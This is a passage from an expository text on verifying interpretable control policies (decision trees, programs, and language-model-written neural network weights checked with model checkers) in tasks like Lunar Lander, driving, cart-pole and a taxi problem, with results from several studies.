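In Lunar Lander, a score of 200 counts as a successful landing, and neither kind of tree with fixed actions reached that score on average. An eight-leaf tree with linear formulas in its leaves matched the best network. Because the formulas are linear, verification still takes little computation, but each leaf is harder to read. For example, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2, and few readers could tell whether that is safe.

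Paleja and colleagues report that their trees outscored neural networks by 33% on average in multi-lane traffic. That average includes a tiny network that scored only 646. The trees outscored the best network by about 3%.

Trees also need meaningful inputs, because a split on the brightness of one pixel would mean very little. VIPER's teacher for Pong played from images, but the tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, which a separate program had extracted. Bastani and colleagues consider this reasonable, since most proofs need a model of the system in terms of such quantities anyway. But in a car or a drone, a neural network often has to extract them from camera images, and a proof about the tree doesn't cover that network's mistakes.

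### Trees without a teacher

Training a tree directly avoids the gap between teacher and copy, but it can create a similar gap between the tree that is trained and the tree that is used. A common method trains a smooth tree, which blends its branches, and then converts each test to a yes or no. In Paleja and colleagues' experiments, this conversion lowered the average score from 226 to −452 in Lunar Lander and from 465 to about −43,500 in lane keeping. Their own method applies yes-or-no tests throughout training and uses the smooth version only to work out how to adjust the thresholds, so the final tree needs no conversion.

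Direct training doesn't make a tree safe, however. In König and colleagues' cart-pole experiments, none of the directly trained trees with nearly perfect rewards passed verification for all 200 steps. One passed for only 27 steps, about half a second of balancing. Over-approximation may account for some of these failures. Retraining from the verifier's counterexamples helped, and two rounds achieved as much as ten rounds without them.

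Paleja and colleagues' driving tests also show how much small trees can vary in safety. On a simulated section of Interstate 94, a four-leaf tree with two-input formulas had no collisions, hard braking or unsafe lane changes in ten episodes. Another four-leaf tree, with one-input formulas, made 30 unsafe lane changes. Ten episodes without a failure are only enough to rule out failure rates above 26% with 95% confidence.

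*In Search of Trees* presents a more systematic algorithm, which searches for the best tree of a given size. The engineer chooses the possible thresholds and some starting states, and the algorithm tries out trees in a simulator. With 20 thresholds for each of Mountain Car's two variables, there are about 42 trillion ways to fill in a tree with seven tests. The algorithm ran only about 45 million of these trees, which took seven and a half minutes. It records the values each test received during a run and skips a tree if its new threshold would not have changed any decision in that run.

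The search time still grows exponentially with the number of tests and thresholds, so the method suits small problems. The resulting tree is optimal only for the chosen thresholds and starting states, so an engineer who needs a proof for every state in a region has to verify the tree afterwards. A tree with seven tests is a good candidate for such verification. Some systems may have no small tree that controls them, in which case the search can show that none exists among the trees it covered.

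### Controllers written by language models

Language models can now write a controller directly as a program, like the steel-mill programs that Siboni and colleagues audited. Those audits were fast but depended on a correct translation of the code into logic.

A language model can also write the weights of a neural network, without any training. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had two language models do this for three small tasks. The weights can encode explicit rules. For a whole number f, for example, two neurons are enough to test whether f is at least c:

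ReLU(f − c + 1) − ReLU(f − c)

This equals 1 if f is at least c and 0 otherwise. In all 18 runs, the first network already achieved the highest possible probability of completing the task.

Gross calculated these probabilities with a *model checker*, a program that records the policy's action in every reachable state and then computes how likely each outcome is. The largest task had 16,496 states. The method works the same way for a decision tree, a program or a neural network, so for systems this small, an interpretable policy is no easier to verify than any other.

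In a further test, a taxi had to complete two jobs and never carry a passenger when it had less than 4 units of fuel. One network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states but met the requirement with probability 1, because its mistakes were in states that didn't matter. The language model then corrected the network using a list of its mistakes, which raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4%, but the new network met the requirement with probability 0. As in the corridor problem, one wrong action in a critical state outweighs hundreds of correct ones elsewhere. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again. All six runs of this test ended with a network that met it.

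The language models also described what their networks were meant to do. An automatic check compared the intended and actual actions in a few states, and these differed for 15 of the 55 networks with the right dimensions. A written explanation of a policy therefore needs checking too.

### Can people find faults by reading?

People might also catch faults by reading a policy, without a verifier. Paleja and colleagues tested part of this idea with 34 participants. Each participant saw a tree, the same kind of tree written out as a paragraph, and a neural network, and had to work out by hand what each would do for given inputs. They were more accurate with the tree than with the network. They were also faster with the tree and the paragraph than with the network, and rated both as more interpretable. Neither practice nor a picture of the traffic scene improved their results.

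Working out what a policy does is easier than judging whether it is right. A reader can easily see that the braking car's first tree makes the car coast at 25 m/s when the gap is above 60 m, but to notice the fault, they also have to know that the car needs 62.5 m to stop. A more relevant study would plant faults of this kind in trees and networks and measure how many the participants find, with and without a verifier.

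In the toy Pong game, the Z3 solver rather than a human reader found the losing position, even though the tree had only 31 nodes. Bastani and colleagues then read the tree to see which decision had caused the loss, and corrected it by adding one test.
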